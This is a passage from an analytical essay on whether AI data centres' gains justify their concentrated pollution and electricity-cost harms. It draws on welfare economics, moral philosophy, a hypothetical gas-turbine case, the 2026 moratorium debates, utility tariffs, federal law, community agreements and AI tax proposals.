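Dollar totals can also make the harm to poor countries look smaller than it is. Estimates of climate damage often value lives in proportion to national income, so a death in a country with a twentieth of American income counts as $500,000 instead of $10 million. American agencies, however, use a single value for everyone in the United States.

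## Does a large total gain justify concentrated harm?

The simplest argument for accepting AI's harms is that its gains are probably many times larger. American data centres caused $24.6 billion of pollution damage in 2025, and Muller attributes 15% of it, or $3.7 billion, to AI. That equals 2.4% of the gain if AI raises American output by 0.5%, and about 12% if AI raises it by only 0.1%.

The arithmetic is correct. These percentages imply an economy of about $31 trillion, so 0.5% of output is $155 billion and 0.1% is $31 billion. The damage would exceed the gain only if AI added less than 0.012% to output.

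### How reliable is the ratio?

Muller takes the 15% from an International Energy Agency estimate of AI's share of data centres' energy use, and writes that a precise figure for AI's share of the damage "remains out of reach". Cryptocurrency mines cause a quarter of the $24.6 billion in damage. If AI accounts for 40% of the rest, as Our World in Data's figures suggest, its damage is about $7 billion. That is 4.5% of the gain if the gain is $155 billion, and 23% if it is $31 billion.

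The 0.5% is illustrative. Muller picked a range of possible increases, guided at the upper end by forecasts that mostly put AI's effect on output below 10% by 2030. Output is also a poor measure of how well off people are. It includes company spending on building data centres and replacing worn-out chips, which is a cost of AI, and it leaves out most of the value of free chatbots.

The survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues allows a more direct check, because it found that AI was worth $172 billion a year to American users. The $3.7 billion of pollution damage is about 2% of that. If every user valued AI only as much as the median user does, the total would be about $16 billion and the damage would be 23% of it, or 44% with the higher estimate of AI's share. So the gain to users alone probably exceeds the pollution damage, even on pessimistic assumptions. However, the comparison counts only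 pollution from power plants and leaves out all other harms, including the accidents and crimes that AI makes possible.

Most of the damage is also climate damage, spread over the whole world and many decades. Local air pollution accounts for $4.59 billion of Muller's total. AI's 15% share is about $690 million, or 69 deaths a year at $10 million each. With a gain of $155 billion, AI would produce more than $2 billion of output for each of these deaths, over 200 times the value that American agencies have usually put on a life. That would be enough to justify the harm if gains and harms to different people simply add up, but many philosophers and some economists think they don't.

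### A case to try the arguments on

Suppose a company can open a data centre two years early by running gas turbines on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. Its service has 100 million users, and getting it early is worth $10 to each of them beyond what they pay. The turbines cause eight deaths over the two years, four among the 3 million people who live within 150 km and four among 300 million people further away. Pollution controls would prevent seven of the deaths and cost $200 million, which the company would pass on to its users.

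| | Gain to users | Deaths | Net gain, at $10 million a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the grid | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turbines without controls | $1,000 million | 8 | $920 million |
| Turbines with controls | $800 million | 1 | $790 million |

The figure for the gain to users is made up, but the number of deaths and the poor return on controls over two years are close to those in Southaven.

### The compensation test

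A change passes the compensation test, or Kaldor-Hicks test, if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed it in 1939, when most economists had given up comparing one person's happiness with another's. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* describes Kaldor's example, Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and landowners poorer. By this test, the repeal was an improvement if people who bought bread could have covered the landowners' losses and still been better off. Whether anyone should actually pay the landowners was, in Kaldor's words, "a political question".

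The turbines easily pass the compensation test, because users could pay $80 million for the risk of death and still be $920 million better off. The payment would have to go to everyone at risk beforehand, since nobody can compensate the dead. At $10 million a life, it would be about $13 for each person within 150 km and 13 cents for each person further away. The controls fail the test, because they cost $200 million and prevent $70 million of harm. By this test, the best choice is to run the turbines without controls, even if users never pay the compensation.

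The usual defence of this conclusion is that governments should pick whatever produces the largest total and then share it out through taxes. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) give the standard version in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*. Suppose high earners pay 30% income tax, and a legislature also passes a wasteful rule that moves another 1% of their income to the poor. High earners now keep 69 cents of each extra dollar. If the legislature repeals the rule and raises the tax to 31%, they still keep 69 cents, so they work as much as before. The poor get the same amount without the waste.

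In Kaplow and Shavell's longer example, the wasteful rule costs $250 per person. Without the rule, the government can collect that $250 in tax while leaving everyone as well off as they were under the rule, then use it to make everyone better off. By the same reasoning, a state that wants to help its poorer residents should allow a useful data centre and tax the people who profit from it, rather than block it.

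This is a good argument against using permits to reduce inequality in general, but a much weaker one for letting a company pollute for free. The efficient rule in Kaplow and Shavell's example is strict liability, under which people pay for the harm they cause, so the company in the turbine case would owe $80 million. They also note that they are writing about the overall distribution of income, not about what particular people deserve. An income tax depends on what a household earns, not on whether it lives next to a turbine, so it can't compensate a few poor households for a harm that other poor households don't suffer.

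### When nobody pays the losers

*Welfare economics*, an essay on the economics blog Interfluidity, states the obvious objection: "Nobody harmed by a change can eat a 'potential' Pareto improvement." (A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.) The essay also gives the case for the test, which is that economists can measure quantities of goods, while the right way to divide them depends on people's values.

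How much the objection matters depends on whether governments usually compensate the people who lose. In *Is Efficiency Biased?*, Liscow assumes that losses "stick", meaning that a policy that hurts the poor doesn't lead the government to give them more. He thinks this is plausible, given how politics works, but calls it an open question. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that politics may keep taxes from redistributing enough, but mostly leave that problem aside.

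Defenders of the test can reply that people lose from some projects and gain from others, so nearly everyone gains overall during their lifetime. That may be true of a long series of unrelated decisions, but decisions about AI are related. Developers build near big power lines and old power plants, so the same neighbourhoods can expect one project after another. The financial gains also go mostly to one group each time, the households that own most of the shares.

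### A change and its reversal

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that a change can pass the compensation test and, once it has happened, undoing it can pass too. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses an example with two people who would each rather have one unit of wheat and one of cotton than two units of either.

| | Before | After |
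|---|---|---|
| He has | 2 wheat | 1 wheat |
| She has | 1 cotton | 2 cotton |

After the change, she could give him one unit of cotton. He would then have one unit of each good, which he prefers to his original two units of wheat, and she would have what she started with, so the change passes. If the change were reversed, he could give her one unit of wheat. She would then have one unit of each, which she prefers to two units of cotton, and he would have one unit of wheat, as he did after the change, so the reversal also passes.

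Scitovsky proposed calling a change an improvement only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal fails. This removes the contradiction but leaves more pairs of situations that the test can't rank, as Choi points out in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*. Just and colleagues reply that reversals hardly ever arise in practice. They can't happen if the winners actually compensate the losers, or if the two people have already made every trade that would benefit both. Otherwise, they require a good that people want less of as they get richer, or a change that increases the economy's capacity to produce some things but reduces its capacity to produce others.

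Scitovsky's paradox can be ignored for the turbines, but it is harder to dismiss for AI as a whole. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains that adding up people's gains and losses in money is consistent if relative prices stay the same, which most cost-benefit studies assume. One set of turbines changes almost no prices, but AI is making translation cheaper and memory chips more expensive. A dollar estimate of AI's net benefit is therefore less meaningful than one for a particular power plant.

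People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Suppose a town would pay $2 million to get rid of some turbines but would want $6 million to accept them, and the turbines are worth $4 million to the company. If the company has the right to run them, the town's $2 million is too little to buy it out. If the town has the right to clean air, the company would pay at most $4 million, which is less than the town would accept. Whoever starts with the right keeps it, so someone has to decide who holds that right before anyone can use these amounts to judge whether the turbines should run.

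### Why richer people's gains count for more

The compensation test measures gains by what people would pay, and rich people can pay more. In Liscow's main example, a city can build parks for $1 million each. A rich neighbourhood would pay $2 million for one and a poor neighbourhood only $500,000, even though both would benefit equally. The efficient choice is therefore to build only in the rich neighbourhood.

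Governments do make decisions this way. According to Liscow's *Democratic Law and Economics*, the US Department of Transportation values an hour saved for bus passengers at $25 and an hour saved for air travellers at $63, which tends to steer money towards airports. *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Liscow and Sunstein, 2024) describes a rich community and a poor one that each ask for $40 million to reduce wildfire risk. The rich community's higher property values count in favour of its project.

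Not every efficient policy is biased towards the rich. Liscow notes that if a factory's smoke costs two laundromats a dollar of profit each, a rich owner and a poor owner would both pay a dollar to stop it. Choi argues that it makes little sense to call a policy biased if it serves the rich and the rich pay for it. He adds that, by Liscow's definition, protecting everyone's property equally would be biased towards the rich, because they own more of it.

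Choi's point about who pays is a good one for parks, but it doesn't help the company with the turbines, whose users pay for the service but not for the pollution. American agencies value every life equally, which reduces the bias in counting the turbines' harms, but the bias remains in counting the gains. If a lawyer would pay $50 to have the service early and a cleaner would pay $2, the lawyer's convenience counts 25 times as much, regardless of how much difference early access makes to each of their lives. Distributional weights are one way to correct for this.

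### Can many small gains outweigh a death?

Nobody in the turbine case gains more than $10, and eight people die. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that small benefits to many people can't together justify a grave harm to one. He imagines a technician named Jones, trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they must do it at once, however many people are watching. Each viewer can object only to missing a few minutes of football, and nobody experiences the viewers' combined disappointment.

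Alastair Norcross, in *Comparing Harms* (1997), replies that people accept trades like this all the time. A lower motorway speed limit would save lives, yet few people think governments are obliged to impose one, even though the higher limit mainly gives drivers convenience. Anyone who rejects all such trades has to give up most deliveries and nearly all electricity.

One possible solution is to compare people's prospects beforehand instead of their eventual outcomes. Johann Frick defends a view of this kind in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In the turbine case, someone living within 150 km faces a risk of 1 in 750,000 over the two years, equivalent to a loss of about $13 at the standard value of life. That is slightly more than the $10 a user gains, so her objection is reasonable even by this standard, unless she is also a user.

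The result is different for the controls, which cost each user $2 and remove nearly $12 worth of risk from each person nearby. If we compare individuals, the neighbour has a much stronger claim than the user, and the company should fit the controls. But they fail the compensation test, because $2 from each of 100 million users adds up to more than the neighbours would gain. I find it hard to see why the number of users should matter so much when none of them would notice the difference in price.

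Scanlon accepted that people may build things like television transmitters even though some of the builders will probably get hurt. But he thought this depended on the employer taking precautions and the workers having a choice about the risk. The company in the turbine case skipped the precautions, and its neighbours had no choice.

### Priority for people who are worse off

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He reasoned that people who didn't know whether they would turn out rich or poor would choose rules that made the worst position as good as possible. He meant this principle for a society's basic institutions, such as its tax system and property law, so it doesn't apply directly to one set of turbines. A Rawlsian would look at the whole system of permits, electricity rates and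 taxes that the turbines belong to. If that system leaves the poorest people better off than any alternative would, they can lose from one project without being treated unjustly. An AI boom whose profits go mainly to people who already own shares would be hard to defend under Rawls's principle.

A common objection to such strict priority is that it would rule out an enormous gain for nearly everyone to avoid a trivial loss for the poorest. Derek Parfit described a milder view in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but large enough gains to better-off people can still outweigh losses to people who are worse off. Distributional weights give similar results for a different reason. They count a dollar for more when it goes to a poor person because it does more for her, while on Parfit's view even the same improvement in well-being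 matters more if it goes to someone worse off.

The weights can stand in for this view in the turbine case. Suppose the users have household incomes of $100,000 and the people who die have $25,000. With a reference income of $80,000 and e at 1.4, the $200 million cost of the controls counts as $146 million. If the value of a life reflects both the weights and what people at that income would pay to avoid the risk, each death counts as about $25 million, so preventing seven is worth $175 million and the company should fit the controls. If every life counts as $10 million, preventing seven deaths is worth only $70 million and the controls still fail the test. The result therefore depends on how lives are valued, a technical choice that few of the people affected have heard of.

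### Rights, consent and a fair procedure

Many people's first reaction to the turbines is that a company has no right to put poison into someone else's lungs. If people have a right not to be poisoned, the size of the gain does not matter, just as a hospital may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with her organs.

Taken literally, the right would forbid almost everything, including driving, because a car's exhaust reaches thousands of people who never agreed to it. Robert Nozick, one of the firmest modern defenders of individual rights, accepted in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a society can't ban all pollution. He suggested allowing activities whose benefits are large enough to cover the cost of compensating the people they harm. His proposal is close to the compensation test, with the large difference that the compensation should actually be paid.

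In the turbine case the payments would total $80 million, which users could easily afford. They could pay 3 million neighbours $13 each, perhaps through electricity bills, but sending 13 cents to each of 300 million people isn't feasible because the postage would cost several times as much. Getting consent from most of the people at risk, or paying them individually, is therefore impractical, and the realistic alternative is for somebody to decide on their behalf.

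The procedure for approving a project therefore matters. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review mainly about engineering, lists limited public consultation, unequal environmental burdens and disputes over Indigenous land among the problems that data centres cause around the world. Under a fair procedure, people would at least learn about a project before it is too late to change it, be able to object and receive answers to their objections. Officials would also have to consider everyone at risk. Mississippi's regulators authorised the Southaven turbines, but most of the people in the worst-polluted area live in Tennessee.

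There are also good objections to relying on procedure. Hearings take time, and the people who attend them tend to have flexible jobs and money for lawyers, so projects may end up in places where residents are less able to refuse them. A fair procedure can also produce an outrageous result, as when a county votes by a large majority to put every noisy building in one small neighbourhood.

*EJAI* (2026) presents an AI tool that uses official documents and community testimony to help residents prepare for public debates about data centres. Its developers warn that others could misuse it to make siting decisions look legitimate, and that it cannot replace "direct civic participation or community consent".

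### Does it matter that nobody knows who will die?

Individual victims of air pollution usually can't be identified. Thomas Schelling's *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968) describes how much this affects people's reactions. The public will send money to a little girl who needs an operation to live until Christmas, but will hardly react to news that worse hospitals will cause slightly more deaths across a state.

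Being unable to name the eight people in the turbine case is a poor reason to care less about them, since they will still die. A better reason to treat unidentified victims differently is that when a risk is spread over millions of people, each of them might rationally accept it in exchange for something small, whereas hardly anyone would accept certain death. But the risk is never spread evenly. People who are old, ill or close to the turbines face much more of it than an average like 1 in 750,000 suggests.

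### Does it matter that the victims may also gain?

Most Americans at risk from AI's pollution could also use AI. By Muller's figures, AI causes $690 million of air pollution damage a year, or about $2 per American, while the median user would want about $137 a year to give AI up. A typical user therefore benefits from AI even after counting her own risk from its pollution.

This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks AI's pollution makes the whole technology indefensible. It is less convincing to people who don't use AI, and older people, who are the most likely to die from PM2.5, probably use it less. It also doesn't justify running the turbines without better controls, because a woman in southern Memphis would still have her chatbot if the controls were installed.

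### Roads and factories

Road crashes kill around 40,000 Americans a year, and hardly anyone proposes to abolish roads. Factories have polluted their neighbours for two centuries. If these harms are acceptable, it seems inconsistent to object to AI, which by Muller's figures causes fewer than a hundred deaths a year through air pollution.

But societies accept roads and factories with conditions. Drivers need a licence and insurance, cars have catalytic converters, and a new factory usually needs a permit that limits its emissions. Mississippi exempted the Southaven turbines from such permits, which gave the AI company easier terms than an ordinary factory would get. Most of the turbines lack the best pollution controls.

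Drivers also endanger one another. George Fletcher argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that people should be able to claim damages for risks that others impose on them and that they don't impose in return. Two drivers on the same road expose each other to about the same danger, so neither has much to complain about unless one drives recklessly. People who live near a turbine impose no comparable risk on the company that owns it. But they also use electricity, some of which comes from power plants that pollute other people's air. The comparison with roads works fairly well for a data centre that runs on the grid and badly for one with its own turbines beside a city.

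### Where the arguments agree

On any of these views, a company should cut pollution when it can do so at no cost, for instance by running its cleanest turbines first. It should also publish what it emits, since nobody can add up harms, compensate victims or consent to a risk without that information.

The views also agree more than their supporters tend to suggest about whether the turbines may run. With controls fitted and payments made for the remaining risk, only someone who believes in an absolute right to clean air would have to forbid them. People who reason like Scanlon or Nozick, or who give priority to the poor, could probably accept them if the decision followed a reasonable procedure. The compensation test ranks this option below running the turbines without controls, because the total gain is $790 million instead of $920 million. Satisfying nearly everyone would therefore cost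 only $1.30 per user in this case.

If the controls cost $9 per user instead, they would use up most of the gain, and people who judge by the total would disagree sharply with people who compare how each individual fares. When a project's gains are small, or the company can't afford to pay for the harm, the compensation test alone may be enough to rule the project out.

### The fight over moratoriums

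In 2026 American politicians argued about these issues through a proposal to pause data centre construction. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a statement from Sanders's office, says that over 100 communities already had local moratoriums. The national one would last until the country had safeguards to make AI safe, ensure that workers share the economic gains, and prevent data centres from raising electricity prices or harming communities. *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes stricter text, under which the ban would end only when Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium".

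Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. It would also stop companies from expanding existing data centres, according to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026).

Sanders's case is partly about procedure. He objects to a few billionaires making decisions that will affect everyone, and wants "serious public debate and democratic oversight" first. The demand that workers benefit is closer to Rawls. A supporter of this bill can accept that AI's total gain is large and still want to stop construction until the government decides who gets that gain.

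Opponents of a moratorium on AI data centers mostly argue that the country as a whole would lose, especially to China. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reports that Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would be waving a "surrender flag". Most lawmakers in both parties have rejected a moratorium. Representative Josh Gottheimer, another Democrat, told Politico that it made "zero sense" to hand AI over to China (Long and Webb, 2026, *'I wouldn't call it panic'*).

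The argument about China depends on whether other countries would build what the United States doesn't. If they would, a pause gives up the gains without preventing the risks that come from AI itself. The sponsors anticipated this, and their bill would ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards. That might slow other countries down, but China also makes its own chips. The argument is much weaker for local harm, because not installing a turbine in Mississippi prevents pollution in Memphis regardless of what China builds.

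A moratorium on new data centres would leave the existing ones running, though both sides tend to argue as if all of AI were at stake. The country would lose only what the new sites would have added, and the existing sites would continue to pollute.

Some opponents point to the local benefits of data centres. Marginal Revolution's *Data centers are good* relies on the county study by Alvarez and colleagues, which found more jobs and higher house prices but also higher electricity prices. Whether these effects are good depends on whether one judges them by their total or by what they mean for a tenant who got none of the jobs.

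In March 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and others pledged at the White House to build or buy new power generation for their data centres and to pay for grid upgrades. If they keep the pledge, it would address much of the complaint about electricity bills. But it may make pollution worse for some people, because one of the quickest ways for a company to supply its own power is to run gas turbines next to the data centre, as happened in Southaven.

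### New York's pause

New York went furthest. In June its legislature passed a bill with a one-year halt to permits for large data centres and measures to protect households (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it at the time, but in July she imposed a one-year pause by her own order (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*).

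Hochul's stated reason was narrower than Sanders's. "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," she said, also mentioning water and noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* reports that the pause is meant to give officials time to write rules that protect residents and the environment. A temporary pause is easier to defend than an indefinite ban because Hochul only has to show that a year's delay does less harm than approving projects on bad terms that may last for decades, not that data centres do more harm than good.

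The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Long and Webb that the industry feared the precedent more than New York itself. By mid-July, lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, though no governor had signed one. Support didn't divide neatly by party. Representative Nancy Mace, a Republican, backed a pause in South Carolina, and Frank Pallone, a leading moderate Democrat in the House, endorsed a national one.

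Companies can avoid a state's pause by building in the next state, which they can't do under a national one. If a project moves from New York, where the grid has plenty of hydroelectric and nuclear power, to a state where the grid burns coal, New Yorkers avoid the noise and the demand on their grid, but total pollution rises and some of it may blow back. Local moratoriums have the same problem on a smaller scale. They let the people beside a site refuse it, which is a kind of consent, but give no say to people who live downwind of the power plants in another county.

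In early December the legislature's bill was on its way to Hochul. Supporters of the bill, including many upstate residents and environmental groups, say her pause doesn't go far enough and want her to sign its stricter rules into law (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*).

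## Can those who gain be made to cover the losses?

New York's officials are using the pause to write their rules. Most of the rules that other states have adopted or proposed deal with electricity bills. A data centre and the households that might pay for it are often customers of the same utility, so regulators can move a cost from one bill to another. It is much harder to make anyone pay for pollution that crosses a state line, or for a job that an employer never advertised.

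### Special electricity rates for data centres

A large-load tariff is an electricity rate with special terms for very large customers. It protects other customers when a utility builds lines and substations for a data centre that then uses less power than planned, or never opens. The usual terms are a minimum payment, a long contract, a deposit or other financial guarantee, and a fee for leaving early.

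Ohio's regulator approved such a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. As Faivre and Cen describe it, large data centres must pay for at least 85% of the capacity in their contracts for up to 12 years. For example, one that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 pays as if it used 85. They must also show that they can afford the commitment, and they must pay an exit fee if they cancel. These terms discourage developers from reserving power for projects they may never build. AEP Ohio reported that data centres' requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13 after the tariff took effect, though some developers may have applied elsewhere instead.

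In the earlier example, a utility took on $300 million a year in extra costs for a data centre that cancelled, and a household's yearly bill rose by $300. If the data centre had owed 85% of those costs, the bill would have risen by only $45. But a data centre could leave after 12 years, and power lines last much longer than that. If the utility spreads its costs over 30 years and the data centre pays only the 85% minimum until it leaves, it will have covered 34% of the total. Other customers pay the rest unless someone else needs the capacity.

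A minimum payment is also worth little if the company that owes it goes bankrupt, and a slump in AI could bankrupt several at once. *Boom or bust* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2025) suggests having data centres pay more of the infrastructure cost upfront, so that they would owe less if they failed.

Ohio's tariff doesn't protect households from higher market prices. AEP Ohio delivers electricity but doesn't own power plants, so the minimum payment covers wires but not generating capacity. A data centre can meet every term of the tariff and still push up the capacity price that everyone on the PJM grid pays.

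*Who pays for the AI power boom?* (Harder, 2026) reports that more than half of American states have taken or considered steps to protect households. That count includes proposals, so it overstates how many people have protection. Meeks and colleagues estimate that a data centre's arrival raised household rates by 2.1%, but their estimate covers 2010 to 2024, before most of these rules. It shows roughly how large a loss the tariffs need to prevent. The tariffs are too new to know whether they prevent it.

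### The federal law of December 2026

On 3 December President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). It speeds up permits for energy projects and makes new AI data centres cover the electricity costs they add (Associated Press, *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays*, 2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity sales between states, has 90 days to propose rules for sharing grid costs (EconoTimes, *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs*, 2026). Households will therefore wait at least several months for much of the protection from these added costs.

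Harder's *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* (2026) describes the terms senators first proposed in the autumn. New data centres of at least 20 megawatts would pay for the generation, storage and lines they made necessary. They would give financial guarantees before a utility built anything, and would still owe money if they left early. They would pay for both new transmission lines and a share of the existing network, a combination that a federal pricing policy had generally prevented for decades.

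Suppose a transmission network costs $100 million a year, and a new data centre needs a $15 million line and will account for a tenth of the network's use.

| What the data centre pays for | Data centre pays | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of everything | $11.5 million | $103.5 million |
| The new line only | $15 million | $100 million |
| The new line and a tenth of the old network | $25 million | $90 million |

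Under the last rule, other customers pay less than they did before the data centre opened. One technology industry official told Harder that some of the provisions were an "unprecedented level of discriminatory treatment". A steelworks that needed the same line could indeed pay less than a data centre. But data centres are adding demand much faster than other industries, and without a special rule other customers may pay for some of that growth.

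The autumn proposal also let regulators charge data centres more than the costs they add and use the excess to lower other customers' bills. This could compensate households for higher market prices, which an ordinary large-load tariff can't do. But a law aimed at new data centres doesn't cover those already running, and PJM's auctions have set capacity prices until May 2029.

The law may also help people with high bills at the expense of people who live near power plants. ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reports that environmental groups expect it to bring more gas plants and make it harder for communities to challenge them in court. The industry official added that strict terms for connecting to the grid could lead some developers to build their own power plants off the grid, like the turbines in Southaven. But EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Law Requiring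 Bitcoin Miners and AI Sites to Bear Assigned* (2026) reports that the law offers lower transmission costs to sites that accept power interruptions. Such sites need fewer new plants and lines.

A narrower bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, had failed in September. It would have added a federal standard for large customers to a 1978 law, under which states generally have to consider such standards but may decline to adopt them. The House passed the bill 417 to 3 (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*), but it received 57 votes in the Senate, too few to advance (Boudreaux, 2026, *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans*). Senate Democrats called it little more than political messaging (National Journal, 2026, *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain*).

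### What a company's promise is worth

Seven large technology companies signed March's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for their own data centres' power and grid upgrades. Experts cited in Fisher's *Who Will Pay for AI's Power Buildout?* warn that the pledge has little force without enforceable contracts and regulator-approved tariffs. A household whose bill rises probably can't enforce a pledge made at the White House, whereas a utility can collect what a company owes under a service contract.

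Companies can also keep the promise in full and still raise other people's bills. Colman and Behr (2026), in *Why the tab for powering data centers will keep rising*, point out that AI increases demand for fuel, gas turbines and other things that every utility needs. Suppose data centres' orders raise the price of a turbine from $100 million to $130 million. The AI company pays $130 million for its own turbine, as promised. But a utility that has to replace an old plant also pays the extra $30 million and passes it on to its customers.

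### Pollution charges stop at the state line

A pollution charge makes a power plant's owner pay for each tonne it emits, ideally an amount equal to the damage that tonne does. The owner then cuts emissions whenever that is cheaper than paying the charge. An emission standard, which limits emissions instead, can prevent the same harm, but the owner pays nothing for the pollution that remains.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the Southaven turbines emit about 1,900 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year, which do $49 million of damage, or roughly $26,000 a tonne. A charge at that level would give the company a good reason to run its cleanest turbines first. But only 18% of the deaths occur in Mississippi. If the state counted only the harm to its own residents, it would set the charge at about $4,600 a tonne, and it might go lower to keep the project's jobs and taxes. Mississippi would also keep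 the money, so even the full charge would reduce the harm in Memphis without compensating anyone there.

Virginia's electricity tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour ($11 per megawatt-hour) is a little over half of the $19 per megawatt-hour in air pollution damage that Muller's figures imply for a data centre there. The tax is the same for electricity from a coal plant and from a wind farm, so it encourages data centres to use less power but not to buy cleaner power. Faivre and Cen warn that uniform taxes can be badly matched to harm, because the same use of electricity or water does much more damage in some places than in others.

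National rules can take account of harm that crosses state lines. In 1990 Congress capped sulphur dioxide emissions from American power plants and let their owners trade permits. Those emissions have since fallen by more than 90%, though cheap natural gas and later regulations explain part of the drop. The Clean Air Act also requires states to prevent pollution that contributes significantly to another state exceeding national air limits. But PM2.5 kills people even where levels are well within those limits. In 2024 the Supreme Court also suspended the EPA's latest plan for applying the requirement to nitrogen oxides. The EPA has since stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air, which makes stricter national standards harder to justify.

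Courts are more likely to stop pollution than to compensate people for it. If the NAACP wins its case over the Southaven turbines, the judge could order the company to cut emissions, but any fines under the Clean Air Act would go mostly to the US Treasury. A Memphis resident who sued for damages would have to show that the turbines made her ill, which is almost impossible.

### Agreements with host communities

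A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a company promises a community money, jobs or limits on nuisance in return for local support. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026) describes one that officials in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, negotiated with Google and the data centre company QTS. Google agreed to pay the city $400,000, apparently each year, for 15 years, and QTS agreed to pay $18 million over 18 years. The two payments total about $1.4 million a year, or about $10 for each of the city's roughly 137,000 residents.

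The deal also includes a 70% tax exemption for 20 years, as long as the project creates at least 31 full-time jobs that pay $26.20 an hour or more. If the exemption covers both companies and their tax bill before the exemption is more than $2 million a year, it costs more than their payments bring in. Large data centres usually owe far more than that. The city may still gain overall, because it collects the other 30% of the tax and would have received nothing if the companies had built elsewhere.

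Agreements can also limit harm. Officials in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated with a developer for several months and got a water cap of 20,000 gallons (76,000 litres) a day, strict noise limits and a commitment to clean energy. El Paso, in the Texas desert, gave Meta an 80% cut in property tax for 35 years for a data centre that is expected to use an average of 750,000 gallons (2.8 million litres) a day at first. Meta says it will recycle its cooling water. The projects differ in size and design, but the contrast suggests that the terms depend a lot on what local officials ask for.

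Brookings mostly describes what companies have promised rather than what they have delivered. Its researchers want agreements to be public and legally binding, with penalties for companies that break them. Residents cannot see the energy and water terms in some existing contracts.

People who live downwind of the power plants have no part in these negotiations because the company doesn't need anything from them, such as the tax break or zoning change that Cedar Rapids can refuse. They include, for example, a family in West Virginia living near a coal plant that supplies a data centre in another state. A promise to use clean energy, like the one in Lancaster, may help such a family, but only if officials where the data centre is built happen to ask for it.

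### Taxing AI

Taxes can raise money for people whom no contract protects, such as translators who have lost their clients. Faivre and Cen describe several American proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would start a public investment fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their shares. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to finance a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed a fund that would share the gains from owning AI companies.

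The choice of what to tax determines which companies pay and how they might avoid paying.

| What the government taxes | What the tax reaches | How a company might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| AI services | Everyday use of AI, but little of the training | Run its own model |
| Rented computing | Training and use in rented data centres | Build its own data centre |
| Data centres' electricity | All their computing, including work other than AI | Move the computing elsewhere |
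| Unusually high profits | The gains of the most successful companies | Report the profits in another country |

A tax on AI services could replace some of the revenue that governments lose when AI replaces workers. An American employee who earns $50,000 and her employer together pay $7,650 a year in federal payroll taxes. But the tax would also make AI more expensive for a nurse who uses it to write up notes, and it is hard to write a law that taxes AI only when it replaces workers.

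Critics object that taxes on AI would slow useful investment. A tax on unusually high profits avoids this problem when returns are predictable, because an investor who needs a 10% return will still accept a project that earns 30% before tax and 20% after it. AI projects are risky, though, and the tax can discourage them if the government doesn't share in the losses. Suppose half of them earn 30% and the other half lose 8%, for an average of 11%. If the government takes half of any return above 10%, the average falls to 6% and the investor puts her money elsewhere. A one-time tax on existing shares can't discourage past investment, but it can discourage new investment if investors expect another such tax.

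The objection is weaker for a charge that covers only pollution. By the higher of the two estimates given earlier, AI's electricity use causes about $7 billion of damage a year in the United States. That is about 1% of the roughly $700 billion that the International Energy Agency expected the largest technology companies to invest in 2026. If such a small charge made a project unprofitable, the project was probably worth less than the harm it did.

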